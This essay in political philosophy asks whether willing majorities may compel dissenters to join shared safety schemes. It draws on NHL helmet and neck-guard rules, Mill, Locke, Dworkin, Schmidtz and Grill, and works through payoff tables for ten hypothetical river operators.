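# Whether and when dissenting minorities may be compelled to join collective safety regimes

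## How a shared safety scheme leaves some people unwilling

A collective safety regime is a shared scheme of rules, tests, reports or precautions for lowering a risk that several parties create or face. Examples include vaccination programmes, pollution limits and the equipment rules of a dangerous sport. Such schemes tend to work better the more people take part, but some people usually refuse. Political philosophers disagree about whether the willing may force them to join. The liberal view, which John Stuart Mill set out in the nineteenth century, is that society may use force on a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Defenders of compulsion reply that people who benefit from a scheme owe a share of its burdens, that a majority may decide for the whole group, or that refusing endangers others. The dispute now extends to the companies that develop the most capable AI systems.

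A dissenter is anyone in the affected group who does not agree to join the scheme, whatever the reason. These reasons vary widely, and much of the moral argument depends on them.

### The hockey players

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens with a case from the National Hockey League. After an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in 1969, Newsweek looked into why players still didn't wear helmets. Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Others feared ridicule, or believed that a helmet would make them play worse and put them at a disadvantage. One player, who the magazine thought spoke for many, said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one because the others didn't. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he said. Don Awrey, shaken by seeing Green's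 injury, announced that he would wear a helmet whatever anybody thought, but Schelling noted that he didn't, as Boston's television viewers knew.

The evidence that players wanted a rule is weaker than the story's fame suggests. In *Hockey No Game for Sissies*, a magazine report of February 1971, Abramson counted about 20 skaters in helmets. Alan Eagleson, the head of the players' union, predicted in the report that the "overwhelming majority" would accept compulsion, because a rule would leave nobody at a disadvantage. But Eagleson was campaigning for helmets, and Bobby Orr and Brad Park, two of the best players of the day, told Abramson that they did not want them. Even Green, after three brain operations, thought helmets had no place in the game. According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, players almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots, but Schelling's article reports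 no such ballot. Many players probably did favour a rule, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

They face a collective-action problem, a situation in which each party does best by not contributing, though all do better if all contribute than if none does. (The philosopher Garrett Cullity uses the term more widely in *The Free Rider Problem*, for any case where conflicting interests threaten an outcome that would be better for everyone.) A player who wears a helmet when no one else does gives up a little speed or standing. If everyone wears one, all the players are protected and none is at a relative disadvantage.

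The league did not require helmets until August 1979, but 70 percent of players already wore them by the 1978–79 season, according to a league and union statement reproduced in Hockey Blog in Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020). The rule applied only to players who signed a first professional contract after June 1, 1979, and players who had signed earlier could sign a waiver. The league lifted the requirement for two seasons from 1992, but hardly any players took their helmets off. Barry (2019), in The Hockey News, names one who did, Greg Smyth, who recalled playing ten league games without a helmet before putting it back on.

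Schelling observed that some good outcomes last once people reach them, because nobody then wants to be the exception. Others need continual enforcement, because each person still gains by not going along. Helmets were closer to the first kind, though habit must have helped, since newcomers after 1979 had never played in the league without one. Schelling also saw that a rule can change what a choice means. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

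### Ten operators and one scheme

A helmet protects mainly its wearer, but many safety regimes produce what economists call a public good. *Public goods and government action* (Anomaly 2015) defines a public good as nonrival, meaning that one person's enjoyment takes nothing from another's, and nonexcludable, meaning that nobody can keep it from those who have not paid. A lighthouse is the standard example. Cullity adds that once anyone receives some public goods, nobody else can avoid them without excessive burden, which is harmless if everybody wants them.

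Suppose ten operators run plants on the same river. Each can join a safety scheme at a cost of 4, and each one that joins lowers the common risk by an amount worth 1 to each of the ten. If *m* operators join, each member gets *m* − 4 and each outsider gets *m*, so every operator gets 6 if all join and 0 if none do. Yet each operator does better by 3 if it stays out, whatever the other nine do, because joining costs it 4 and its own contribution brings it only 1. The group as a whole gains 6 each time an operator joins, since the benefits to all ten add up to 10.

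Five is the smallest group whose members gain by joining when nobody else does. They get 1 each, while a group of four would only break even. Schelling called this threshold *k* and said the people in such a group are better off for joining, though "resentful of the free riders". If eight join, members get 4 each and the two outsiders get 8 each. Members gain even without the other two, but the scheme is not quite secure, because any member who quit would go from 4 to 7.

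The effect of the eight compelling the two depends on why the two refuse. They may be free riders, who value the scheme as much as anyone but want others to bear the cost, or honest holdouts, who would not value it enough to join even if that were the only way to have it. In the table, the honest holdouts value the scheme at zero.

| | Eight in, two out | All ten in |
|---|---|---|
| Each willing member | 4 | 6 |
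| Each outsider, if a free rider | 8 | 6 |
| Each outsider, if an honest holdout | 0 | −4 |
| Group total, with two free riders | 48 | 60 |
| Group total, with two honest holdouts | 32 | 40 |

The total rises in both cases. A free rider loses a privileged position but still ends up 6 better off than with no scheme, while an honest holdout ends up 4 worse off. A group that includes honest holdouts does not, strictly, face a collective-action problem, because not everyone does better when all join. Schelling described a similar case, in which the total is greatest when everybody joins but the fifth of the population that benefits least suffers a net loss by joining.

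He added that the losers might share in the gain. In the example, the eight members gain a combined 16 from compulsion and the two holdouts lose a combined 8, so the eight could compensate the holdouts in full and still keep 8. The holdouts could then object only to the compulsion itself. But compensation gives every free rider a reason to pose as an honest holdout, and Anomaly observes that negotiators often cannot tell the two apart when a good is global in scope.

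A rising total is not much of a safeguard either, because it can rise even when some members lose. Suppose five of the ten operators are honest holdouts. The five willing operators get 1 each from a scheme among themselves. If they compel the rest to join, they get 6 each and the holdouts fall to −4 each, yet the total rises from 5 to 10. Anomaly gives the example of a public park, which is a nuisance to people with pollen allergies, and argues that where some of those who pay find the good harmful, public provision looks more like redistribution than mutual benefit. Schelling wrote that organising a disciplined choice is "their problem, not necessarily ours", and "they" may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or bigots running a boycott.

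The arithmetic doesn't settle the moral question of whether the willing may take this gain from the unwilling. It also assumes that every operator's precautions count equally and add up, but some risks depend on the least careful party.

### Five kinds of dissenter

Compulsion is easiest to justify for free riders. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* discusses laws that cap the working week at forty hours. Each employee may judge the cap to be in their interest and still gain by working longer while others keep to it. Compulsion then serves, in a phrase Dworkin borrows from Mill, "to give effect to that judgment" rather than to override it. This reasoning depends on everyone concerned recognising the benefit, as free riders do.

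Newsweek's anonymous player would have worn a helmet if he were sure that others would too. People often call him a free rider, but he had no wish to play bareheaded against helmeted opponents. In the ten-operator scheme, the first to join ends up at −3 if nobody follows. Cullity points out that people also hate being a "sucker", so much that they may refuse to contribute even when contributing would benefit them. Such people need assurance that others will join, and a promise that binds only if enough others sign might provide it without force.

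Some hockey players sincerely preferred to play without helmets. Ron Duguay told Barry that he felt confined in a helmet and did not even wear hats. Craig MacTavish, the last NHL player to go without one, also found playing bareheaded more comfortable. Neither man was waiting for others to wear helmets first or taking advantage of his opponents' helmets. Liberal objections to compulsion rest largely on cases like theirs.

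A safety doubter shares a regime's aim but believes it will not reduce the risk, or will increase it. Gray, in *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule*, quotes the coach Don Cherry warning in 1979 that helmets would lead to more stick play. Two of the last players without helmets told Barry much the same from experience. Harold Snepsts said he saw sticks rise as visors spread, and Brad Marsh reported more dirty hits during the months he wore a helmet after a concussion. These are anecdotes from men with a habit to defend. Other doubters have had better grounds. Schelling cites a 1972 report that the United States had seen no confirmed case of smallpox since 1949, while complications from the vaccine killed six to eight Americans a year. The Public Health Service had by then stopped recommending routine vaccination of children. Anomaly, by contrast, gives the example of parents who refused the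 measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of a bogus link with autism, and some of whose children died.

Doubt is a special case because no one can say whether compulsion helps or harms the doubters without first settling whether the scheme works. In the ten-operator example, if the doubters are wrong, they gain 6 from universal membership like everybody else. If they are right and the scheme does nothing, all ten operators lose 4.

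The last kind of dissenter objects on principle to being compelled, but may think the precaution excellent. T.J. Oshie wore a neck guard after a skate blade killed the former NHL player Adam Johnson in 2023, and his company sold protective turtlenecks. RMNB's *NHL will reportedly mandate neck guards for new players starting in 2026-27* reports that he still opposed an immediate mandate. "We're grown men," he said, though he limited the point to "at least now, middle of season". Wayne Gretzky signed the 1979 waiver that allowed him to play without a helmet, but he always wore one. His reasons are unknown, but this is what one would expect of someone who wanted wearing a helmet to be his own choice.

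These five kinds of refusal look alike from outside. In a poll by The Athletic after Johnson's death, 78 percent of NHL players opposed a neck-guard mandate, and those players could include all five kinds of refuser. One person can also have several motives at once, or give a respectable motive in place of the real one.

### What a regime may demand

In the example, joining carried a fixed burden of 4. Real regimes impose different demands, some much more intrusive than others. These demands are listed below from lightest to heaviest, based on how far each replaces dissenters' control over their own actions.

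1. Paying. The dissenter hands over a sum and carries on as before. The loss has a known size and the group can refund it. It is still an interference: Dworkin includes compulsory saving for retirement in his list of restrictions on liberty.
2. Reporting. The dissenter must disclose facts about their own conduct, and nobody can take a disclosure back. Dworkin finds no real interference with the consumer's liberty in truth-in-advertising laws, which only supply information. The seller, however, does act under compulsion, and a dissenter is in the seller's position.
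3. Being tested. Other people examine the activity by standards the dissenter did not choose, and may find what no report would have mentioned. The activity itself goes on.
4. Stopping an activity until tested. The cost now grows with every day of delay and depends on the tester's speed and good faith. Professional licensing, also on Dworkin's list, works this way, with fines or jail behind it.
5. Becoming a member of a particular body. Schelling describes an organised coalition as one with a decision rule and a means of discipline, which can make a collective choice on its members' behalf. A compelled member is therefore exposed to burdens that nobody has yet proposed.

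The size of a demand can change this order. A ruinous levy is worse than a one-page form, and a firm with a valuable secret might gladly pay to avoid reporting it. The order seems right for demands that are about equally burdensome, though dissenters differ in which demands they mind most. A payment takes away most of what a free rider hoped to gain. A safety doubter may welcome tests, which could prove the doubt correct, but resist a halt. Someone who objects to compulsion on principle will probably find membership hardest to accept.

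A regime can also require a result and let people choose how to achieve it. The NHL's neck-guard rule, in force since the start of the 2026–27 season for players with no previous NHL games, allows any product that scores at least A5 for cut resistance on a published industrial standard, according to the text in Tri-City News.

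## The liberal case against forcing the unwilling to join

Letting people choose how to meet a requirement makes it easier to bear, but the requirement still has to be justified. On the liberal view, that burden falls on those who want to impose it, and dissenters need not give a reason for refusing. This view rests on claims about harm and consent that Mill and John Locke made long before economists had a theory of public goods. Its modern defenders add an argument about honest holdouts, which is probably the hardest for supporters of compulsion to answer.

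### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that force against a competent adult is justified only to prevent harm to others, a rule philosophers call the harm principle. Under this rule, the person's own good is not enough, however sure other people are about it. Mill denied both one person and "any number of persons" the authority to compel someone for their own good, so a hundred neighbours who wear helmets have no more right than a single neighbour to make somebody else wear one.

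Dworkin separates two claims in Mill's principle. The first is that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason for force, which he thinks only extreme pacifists or anarchists would deny. The second is that a person's own good never is. In many safety schemes, however, the dissenter neither harms others nor needs protection but fails to help, like someone who stays at home while the neighbours build a flood wall. Read strictly, the principle forbids force here too, since it allows force only to prevent harm. But later in the same chapter, Mill let society make people testify in court and take a fair share in the common defence, or in other joint work necessary to society's interest. A liberal who wants to protect the person who stays at home from compulsion must either reject that passage or argue that few schemes are necessary in Mill's sense.

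Mill opposed forcing people for their own good partly because he thought the public would probably interfere wrongly in purely personal matters. He believed that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else does, and care more about them. This argument is weaker for safety schemes than for most things, because an operator may know its own plant better than any inspector and still know little about how ten plants together affect a river. Dworkin also quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who found Mill's protests against paternalism excessive, partly because fewer people still believed that individuals know their own interests best.

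Dworkin finds another argument in *On Liberty* that does not depend on whether the dissenters are right. Being able to choose is part of being an autonomous person, and force denies people that status even when it improves their lives. Someone who doubts a safety scheme, or objects to it on principle, therefore has a complaint that evidence of its success cannot answer. The argument applies better to individuals than to companies, which have no lives of their own to lead. A company's owners and staff can object on their own behalf, but the rules usually leave most of their lives unaffected.

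### Locke on those who stay out

Locke had earlier argued from consent for a similar limit on force. In section 95 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (reprinted in *Of Property and Government*), he argues that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody can be subjected to another's political power without consenting to it. Any number of people may still unite for their safety, "because it injures not the freedom of the rest", who keep the liberty they had before.

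The willing can therefore go ahead without the unwilling, but they gain no authority over them. Majority rule applies only within the community. Klosko (1992) notes that Locke has each person who joins agree to accept the majority's decisions. In the ten-operator example, if eight operators form a scheme, the two outside it are no better or worse off if they are honest holdouts, and better off if they are free riders. Either way, they can't complain about the scheme, and on Locke's account the eight have no claim on them.

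But a collective arrangement can take options away from outsiders. An undated commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education quotes a critic of compulsory union membership in the United States. Unions there had fought for the exclusive right to bargain for every employee in a workplace, members or not, and then complained that non-members enjoyed the results for free. The critic replied that these workers were "not free riders but forced riders", because they had lost the right to bargain for themselves. A safety scheme could do something similar if, for instance, its members persuaded every insurer to refuse outsiders. Locke's argument protects the right to form a scheme only as long as outsiders keep their own options.

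### The worker who wants the longer day

Mill himself described a case in which force seems to serve people's own choices. In book V, chapter xi of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he lists it among the exceptions to the doctrine that individuals are the best judges of their own interest. He accepts that people in this case judge correctly, but they cannot act on their judgment unless they act together.

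He supposes that factory workers could cut their day from ten hours to nine for the same or nearly the same wages, and that workers in general believe this. A worker who cut his hours alone would lose either his job or a tenth of his wages. If all the others cut theirs, he could keep working ten hours and earn an extra hour's wages. The table shows what one worker earns if the old day's pay was 90 pence and stays the same for nine hours.

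| | Others work ten hours | Others work nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| He works ten hours | 90 | 100 |
| He works nine hours | 81, or no job | 90 |

A worker who values a free hour at 5 pence would rather work nine hours for 90 pence than ten hours for the same pay. But while the others work ten hours, taking an hour off costs him 9 pence in wages, and once they work nine it costs him 10. He therefore works ten hours whatever the others do, and so does everyone like him. Mill thought a voluntary agreement would fail for the same reason, unless public opinion enforced it about as rigorously as a law. A law with penalties might then be the only way for the workers to get what they all want.

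Mill would have preferred to let a worker who wanted the longer day work it. If a large majority kept to nine hours, he wrote, "there would be no harm done", and his ideal was a quiet change of custom that left everyone free to depart from it. But he feared that so many would depart from it that long hours would become a necessity even for those who disliked them. The worker's pay would then fall from 100 pence back to 90, so a law limiting hours would deprive him only of a gain that could not last.

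This is a good answer to a free rider, who prefers nine hours for everybody to ten hours for everybody, but it fails for an honest holdout, who prefers ten. Almost nobody would have a reason to prefer ten hours if pay stayed exactly the same, but Mill allowed for wages that were only "nearly as high". Suppose that ten hours brought 90 pence and nine brought 86. A worker who values the free hour at 5 pence would gain 1 from the law, while one who badly needs the money, and values the hour at only 2, would lose 2. Warning this second worker that everyone will drift back to ten hours without a law won't persuade him, because he prefers ten hours. Mill's conclusion doesn't cover him, because it applies only where shorter hours are in the interest of each worker, which Mill offered as a supposition.

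He did not recommend the law either. He said that nobody in Britain had ever demanded such a law, and earlier in the chapter he opposed legal limits on women's factory hours because factory work gave women an independence they lacked elsewhere.

In Mill's other example, unanimity is even less plausible. Edward Gibbon Wakefield proposed setting a high price on unsettled colonial land, so that new arrivals would work for wages for some years before buying a farm. Mill argued that this served everyone, since a settler who waited would find his land worth more, but that nobody would wait unless others did. Critics replied that settlers could judge for themselves when to buy. Mill answered that their principle would also justify abolishing the laws against theft, because each person gains from a general ban on robbery but has no reason to hold back alone. But the two cases differ, because hardly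 anybody prefers a world in which everyone may steal, whereas a settler might reasonably prefer a poor farm now to a better one in five years.

In 1972 Dworkin drew on Mill's passage about working hours to defend the forty-hour week. His defence requires everyone concerned to recognise the benefit, whereas Mill required only that workers "generally" be convinced. But people can recognise a benefit and still not think it worth what they must give up. Dworkin observes that most motorcyclists value their safety and may still care more about riding without a helmet. The worker who loses 2 pence likewise knows that leisure is a good thing but can't afford it.

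### Rules made for the majority's sake

By the 1980s several philosophers held that restricting a whole group is not paternalistic towards a dissenting minority if the reason is to benefit the members who want the restriction. Kalle Grill calls this the standard view in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (2009).

Richard Arneson argued in 1980 that a ban on duelling is not paternalistic if the reason for it is that men wish to live where nobody can challenge them, though it may be unfair to men who want to go on duelling. A man may have this wish even though he would fight to save his honour if challenged. In 1983 Dworkin applied the same reasoning to towns that add fluoride to drinking water to protect people's teeth, where the majority is promoting its own welfare and the minority gets fluoride too. Joel Feinberg agreed in 1986, adding that a rule of this kind might still be unfair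 or unwise.

If a town fluoridates its water for the majority's benefit, the standard view can answer the complaint that it treats objectors as too foolish to look after their own teeth. But Grill doubts that a rule's justification depends on its makers' motives, since a politician might pass a good rule to win a bet. He also thinks policy-makers should ask how much weight each side's wishes deserve. The standard view gives them no way to ask this, because it assumes they have already chosen whom to benefit.

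Grill's main objection is that the standard view leaves out the restriction itself. Objectors to fluoridation get fluoridated water whatever the council's reasons. Grill quotes Norman Daniels, a philosopher who works on health policy, writing in 2008 about workplace safety rules. Daniels pointed out that calling such a rule non-paternalistic because the majority wants it ignores the libertarian insistence that the minority's autonomy is "a right, not a privilege so easily suspended at majority whim". Arneson and Feinberg allow that the minority may have a complaint about fairness, but they don't mention liberty in the passages that Grill quotes. Taken alone, their reasoning would let a health-obsessed majority impose its regimen on everybody.

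*Paternalism by and towards Groups* (Grill, 2018) gives a further reason not to rely on the label "paternalistic". Legislators may vote for the same law for different reasons, some to protect the people it restricts and others to protect the environment or their own careers. A law can also be paternalistic towards some of the people it affects and not towards others. There may then be no clear answer to whether the law is paternalistic overall, and Grill thinks the question matters less than philosophers have supposed.

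The dissenter's complaint can be stronger when the rule is for someone else's benefit. In his 1972 article, Dworkin discussed laws that restrict some people to protect others, such as a ban on making cigarettes. He suggested that these might need stronger reasons than ordinary paternalism, because the manufacturers "do not even have the solace" of losing their liberty in their own interest. He had willing smokers in mind, but the same seems true of people who object to fluoride, if the town makes them accept it for the sake of others rather than their own.

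### Honest holdouts and forced riders

David Schmidtz developed this complaint in *The Limits of Government* (1991), which criticises a common justification for state power. According to that justification, people cannot obtain public goods by acting separately, so the state helps them by making everybody contribute. Even if nobody wants the state to take their own money, everybody may want it to take everybody's. The justification is attractive because it seems to assume very little about morality. Schmidtz called it a benign kind of paternalism, because it gives people what they already want. Anomaly prefers Dworkin's usage, on which a law is not paternalistic if everyone needs it to reach a goal they share. The disagreement doesn't affect honest holdouts, because they don't share the goal.

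*Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of the book, reports the main steps of Schmidtz's reply, which are outlined below.

1. The public-goods argument justifies compulsion on the ground that everyone who has to contribute gets something they value more than their contribution.
2. People want different things, so some of those who refuse to contribute are likely to be honest holdouts.
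3. If a group has no honest holdouts, or can tell who they are, the other members can sign a contract that binds only if all of them sign. They don't need compulsion.
4. So compulsion may be necessary only where a group contains honest holdouts and cannot tell them from free riders.
5. But there, any compulsion that catches the free riders also makes honest holdouts pay for what other people want.
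6. Defenders of compulsion must therefore justify using some people as means to the ends of others, and efficiency alone does not justify that.

The claim that people's wants differ is hard to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, public goods are rarely, if ever, provided without making someone worse off. The claim about contracts is much more doubtful, at least for large groups. But the failure of such contracts would show only that compulsion may be necessary more often, and the honest holdouts would still be paying for something they don't want.

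The ten-operator example shows why appealing to efficiency doesn't help justify compulsion. Compelling the last two operators raises the total whether they are free riders or honest holdouts, so a group that looks only at totals has no reason to distinguish them. Schmidtz wrote that pointing to efficiency "does not even begin to discharge the burden of proof".

Schmidtz did not conclude that compulsion is always wrong. In his doctoral dissertation, *Public goods and the justification of political authority* (1988), he granted that coercion may turn out to be necessary once theorists admit how messy real cases are. He added that the same messiness makes coercion harder to justify. If nobody knows who wants the good, contracts are harder to arrange, and a law is more likely to compel people who do not want it.

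Economists have also used the term "forced riders" for people in this position. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's Macmillan textbook applies it to those who must contribute to a public good even though they gain little from it or even lose. Its example is a pacifist whose taxes pay for national defence. The non-union workers in the dispute over union membership complained mainly that they could not decline a service, whereas the pacifist also has to pay for one. Someone compelled to join a safety regime may well have both complaints.

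Some liberals object to compulsion, as libertarians do. John Rawls, whose theory of justice supports a good deal of redistribution, saw no more reason to make citizens pay for benefits they don't want but others do than to make them cover other people's private expenses (quoted in Bieber and de Jongh, 2023, *Reconfiguring essential and discretionary public goods*). Many philosophers nevertheless make an exception for goods that justice requires. Chiara Cordelli contrasts national defence with fireworks. Both reach people who haven't paid, but a government has no authority to make people pay for fireworks just because others would enjoy them.

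Protection from serious danger is more like defence than fireworks, so the exception could cover many safety regimes. But Bieber and de Jongh argue that one good can be partly essential and partly optional. City parks are normally used mainly for recreation, but during the COVID-19 lockdowns many people relied on them for their physical and mental health. How much of a good the state supplies and how much risk remains can also matter. An honest holdout probably can't object to sharing the cost of whatever basic protection justice requires, but can still object to paying for extra safety that other people happen to want. As Bieber and de Jongh acknowledge, this reply to Schmidtz assumes that what justice requires does not depend on people's preferences, an assumption some holdouts would reject.

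### A veto for every dissenter

Supporters of compulsion can also appeal to liberty. People often shape their lives by closing off their own options. Grill gives the examples of putting an alarm clock out of reach and asking a friend to keep the car keys. Some options can be closed only for a whole group. If every dissenter may refuse, one person can prevent everyone else from living under a rule they have chosen. Grill sees this as a dilemma for liberals, who want people to be able to direct their own lives but also want nobody restricted without consent.

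Part of the liberal answer is that those who refuse to join usually can't stop the others from going ahead. Eight operators gain 4 each from their scheme without the other two, and would gain only 2 more each if those two joined. The eight already have the freedom that Locke described. They lack the other two operators' contribution, and it is less obvious that they have a right to it.

Liberals can also distinguish binding oneself from binding other people. Someone who wants to exercise more may promise to meet a friend at the gym. If the friend declines to come, the plan fails, but nobody has taken away anyone's liberty. Most large projects also depend on other people agreeing to take part, and their organisers don't usually think a refusal entitles them to use force.

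These answers are much less convincing when a scheme needs everybody. Suppose that the operators' scheme worked only if all ten joined, and that one of them was an honest holdout. The other nine would gain 6 each, or 54 altogether, and the holdout would lose 4. The nine could pay the holdout 4 and keep 50. But the holdout could ask for nearly all of the 54, and any of the nine could refuse to sign and make a similar demand. Kominers and Weyl (2011) conclude in *Concordance among holdouts* that voluntary arrangements that pay for themselves cannot provide public goods in large groups of self-interested people. Real people are not always so self-interested, but a single person who was could block a scheme that needed everybody. Klosko makes a related objection to Schmidtz's contract, that a demand for unanimity gives a person who refuses "enormous strategic leverage" and that free riders can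 pretend to be honest holdouts. The right to refuse would then protect extortionists as well as people who honestly object.

Fluoridation raises the problem without any extortion. If a town has one water supply, either the people who want fluoride go without it or those who object have to drink it. It matters what each side can do if it loses. J.D. Trout, whom Grill quotes in defence of fluoridation, notes that fluoride pills cost more and work less well than treated water. That is a disadvantage, but people who want fluoride can still take pills, while objectors would have to find other water to drink. The liberal therefore has the better case if pills are affordable.

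Mill's workers have no equivalent of the pills. If enough of them choose ten hours, the rest must work ten as well, so the dissenters have done more than decline to help. But it isn't clear that they have harmed anyone in the sense the harm principle requires. In *On Liberty* Mill held that people have no right to protection from losing out to competitors. A liberal who allows a nine-hour law is relying on something besides the harm principle, and a worker who prefers ten hours for everybody will not have consented to the law.

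How far liberals can meet the objection therefore depends on how strict they are. A strict libertarian accepts that the group may have to do without its scheme. Mill was more flexible. In his *Principles* he held that leaving people alone should be the general practice, and that anyone who wants to depart from it must show that "some great good" requires this. On that view a group might compel the last holdout when the danger is grave and the scheme would otherwise collapse, but it could not claim that the holdout had agreed. The nine operators might remove the holdout's veto but pay 4 for the loss, instead of whatever the holdout demanded. That would stop the extortion and leave an honest holdout no poorer, though a free rider who lied convincingly would also collect the 4.

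## Justifications that depend on how many people consent

The nine operators might claim that their group had agreed to the scheme, since nine of its ten members wanted it, even though the last holdout had not agreed. Grill uses the term "group consent" for treating a divided group as if it had agreed as a whole because enough of its members agreed. This justification for compulsion is count-sensitive, meaning that its strength depends on the number or fraction of people who consent. If it worked, liberals could compel a few dissenters and still say that compulsion needs consent.

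The philosophers who held the standard view in the 1980s assumed that a majority was enough. In *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, Grill asks what would count as enough. He assumes for the sake of argument that group consent has moral force, though he admits that strict libertarians would reject this and that group consent is only a metaphor. He also distinguishes group consent from the authority of a democratic vote. A doctor needs the consent of the patient being treated, and a vote among all the patients could not replace it. Group consent is supposed to do for a group what that patient's consent does, and a bare majority may not be enough for that.

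### Whose consent should count

Grill starts with the simplest rule, which is that a group consents if a large enough fraction of its members do. He thinks that the more libertarian a liberal is, the higher the fraction should be. But people can consent to a restriction that hardly affects them. Suppose that most members of a group almost never choose some unhealthy option and the rest choose it often. The majority accept a ban because they think it would be good for the others. They have consented mainly to restricting other people for those people's own good, which Mill's principle forbids no matter how many people consent in this way.

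A second rule therefore counts only those who consent out of self-interest. Grill tests it on a local ban on gambling, with a required fraction of 70 percent. Of the group's 24 members, 20 are addicts who want the ban for their own sake, two hardly ever gamble and accept it for the addicts' sake, and two love gambling and refuse. The addicts make up 83 percent of the group, so the group consents. If five more people arrive who hardly gamble and accept the ban out of altruism, the share falls to 69 percent and the group no longer consents. If four more gambling enthusiasts arrive instead, the share is 71 percent and the group still consents.

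The comparison is slightly unfair, because Grill adds five altruists but only four objectors, and a fifth objector would also have brought the share down to 69 percent. But the rule is flawed because it gives someone who accepts the ban the same weight as someone who has to obey it unwillingly. Grill's third rule compares the self-interested consenters with the objectors alone, and the last column of the table shows the result.

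| | Want the ban for themselves | Accept it for others | Refuse | Self-interested share of everyone | Self-interested share, leaving out altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 20 | 2 | 2 | 83% | 91% |
| Five more altruists | 20 | 7 | 2 | 69% | 91% |
| Four more objectors | 20 | 2 | 6 | 71% | 77% |

Altruists now make no difference, and it would take seven more objectors to end the group's consent. But some people who might gain from the ban still vote against it for altruistic reasons, because they think others are giving up their freedom too lightly. A fourth rule excludes them as well, counting only self-interested consent and refusal. This rule also has an odd result. In a group of a million altruistic consenters and three self-interested members, a two-to-one vote among the three would decide the matter. Grill considers giving altruists less weight instead, and splitting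 one person's consent between motives, since most people who support a health measure want it partly for themselves and partly for others.

These refinements make sense, but they depend on people's motives, which a ballot doesn't record. An operator might join the river scheme because it fears for its own plant or because it distrusts everyone else's. If only the first motive counted, any operator that wanted the scheme would say it feared for its own plant. Grill presents his rules as an ideal that policy-makers can only approximate, but an approximation that anyone can manipulate by misreporting their reasons may be worse than simply counting who consents.

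### What each side stands to lose

Counting people also leaves out how much they care. Grill illustrates this with two groups of soldiers, each with 81 percent in favour of a decree.

In Sparta, the decree would ban soldiers from lying around in the barracks courtyard in the afternoons. The 81 percent who support it like its spirit, but they would spend the time walking in the fields rather than training more. The other 19 percent find the training almost unbearable, and get through it only because they can share their troubles in the courtyard. In Athens, the decree would build a courtyard. The 81 percent who support it are close to despair for lack of conversation, and the courtyard would matter enormously to them. The other 19 percent dislike the idea, though they wouldn't mind the slightly longer walk to the fields.

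Under a rule that requires 80 percent support, both the Athenians and the Spartans count as consenting. If support in Athens dropped to 79 percent, only the Spartans would. Grill finds this unreasonable, and it is hard to disagree. He compares Sparta to a pub smoking ban that light smokers want and heavy smokers dread, leaving aside smoke's harm to others. Athens resembles a product-safety law that most people urgently want and a few libertarians oppose on principle.

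There are two ways to account for the stakes. One is to drop fractions and say that a group consents if those who consent would gain more than those who refuse would lose. The other is to keep the fraction but adjust each side's numbers for what its members stand to gain or lose.

The two approaches can give opposite answers for the ten operators. With eight willing operators and two honest holdouts, the eight gain a combined 16 from compulsion and the two lose a combined 8, so the group consents on the first approach. On the second, which weights each side's numbers in proportion to its stakes, the consenters' share is 16 out of 24, or 67 percent. That would fall short of a 70 percent requirement, although the unweighted share, 80 percent, would meet it. The first approach is far more permissive. Even if five of the ten were honest holdouts, the willing five would gain 25 from compulsion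 and the holdouts would lose 20, so the group would count as consenting although half of its members refused.

Grill then asks whether to count gross or net effects. Someone who wants a gambling ban to stop his Friday sprees may also lose a harmless Sunday poker game. Gross counting counts only the benefit to him, since he consents, while net counting also subtracts the loss of the poker game. Grill thinks net counting is more natural, because people deciding how to live weigh a choice's drawbacks as well as its advantages.

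But net counting makes it irrelevant who consented. Call the total net benefit to the consenters *B* and the total net loss to the objectors *L*. The group consents if *B* is greater than *L*. *L* can be negative, because some objectors may benefit from a policy they refuse, as people who object to fluoride may still get better teeth. The condition is the same as *B* − *L* being greater than zero, and *B* − *L* is the net benefit to everyone counted. If altruists' gains and losses count too, as Grill thinks consistency requires, the rule becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Taken literally, it would count a group as consenting to a policy that every member had refused, provided the policy was good for them. Grill notes that refusal can still matter indirectly, since an unwanted restriction burdens a person more than a welcome one.

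Gross counting avoids this, because a benefit that someone has refused never counts as a reason to impose it. It also fits better with the argument Dworkin found in Mill, that forcing people denies their standing as choosers even when it improves their lives. Grill tests gross counting against a cigarette tax. Some smokers know that the tax would help them smoke much less, but oppose it because they object to being taxed. Grill thinks it is less important for these smokers to escape the tax than for smokers whom it would not help at all. Someone who wears a neck guard but opposes a mandate might well reply that they object to being forced, however useful the guard is.

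Grill finds the case for net counting stronger but leaves open both that choice and whether to keep the idea of group consent at all. A liberal put off by this complexity might, like the libertarian Robert Nozick, forbid restricting anyone against their will except to avert catastrophe. Grill thinks this would greatly limit people's power to shape their lives together. He suggests it may be more sensible to justify public health policy without appealing to group consent.

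### The best majority

None of Grill's rules specifies how large a fraction is enough. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had already proposed working this out by asking which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing which later votes he would win or lose.

The person faces two kinds of cost. External costs are what he expects to lose through decisions that others make against his interests. These fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because he can veto anything that would hurt him. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and these rise with the number who must agree. The best rule sets that number, *n*, where the sum of the two costs is lowest.

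Decision costs rise most steeply near unanimity. When everyone must agree, any one person can hold out for most of the gain, as the last of the ten operators could. If all but one must agree, the others can turn to someone else. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, gives the example of American towns where any 20 percent of nearby property owners can block a change in how a piece of land may be used. Getting 80 percent to agree is much easier than getting everyone to agree.

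The table applies the method to a group of ten, with invented figures for what one member expects to lose under each rule.

| Members who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| 4 | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| 6 | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| 7 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
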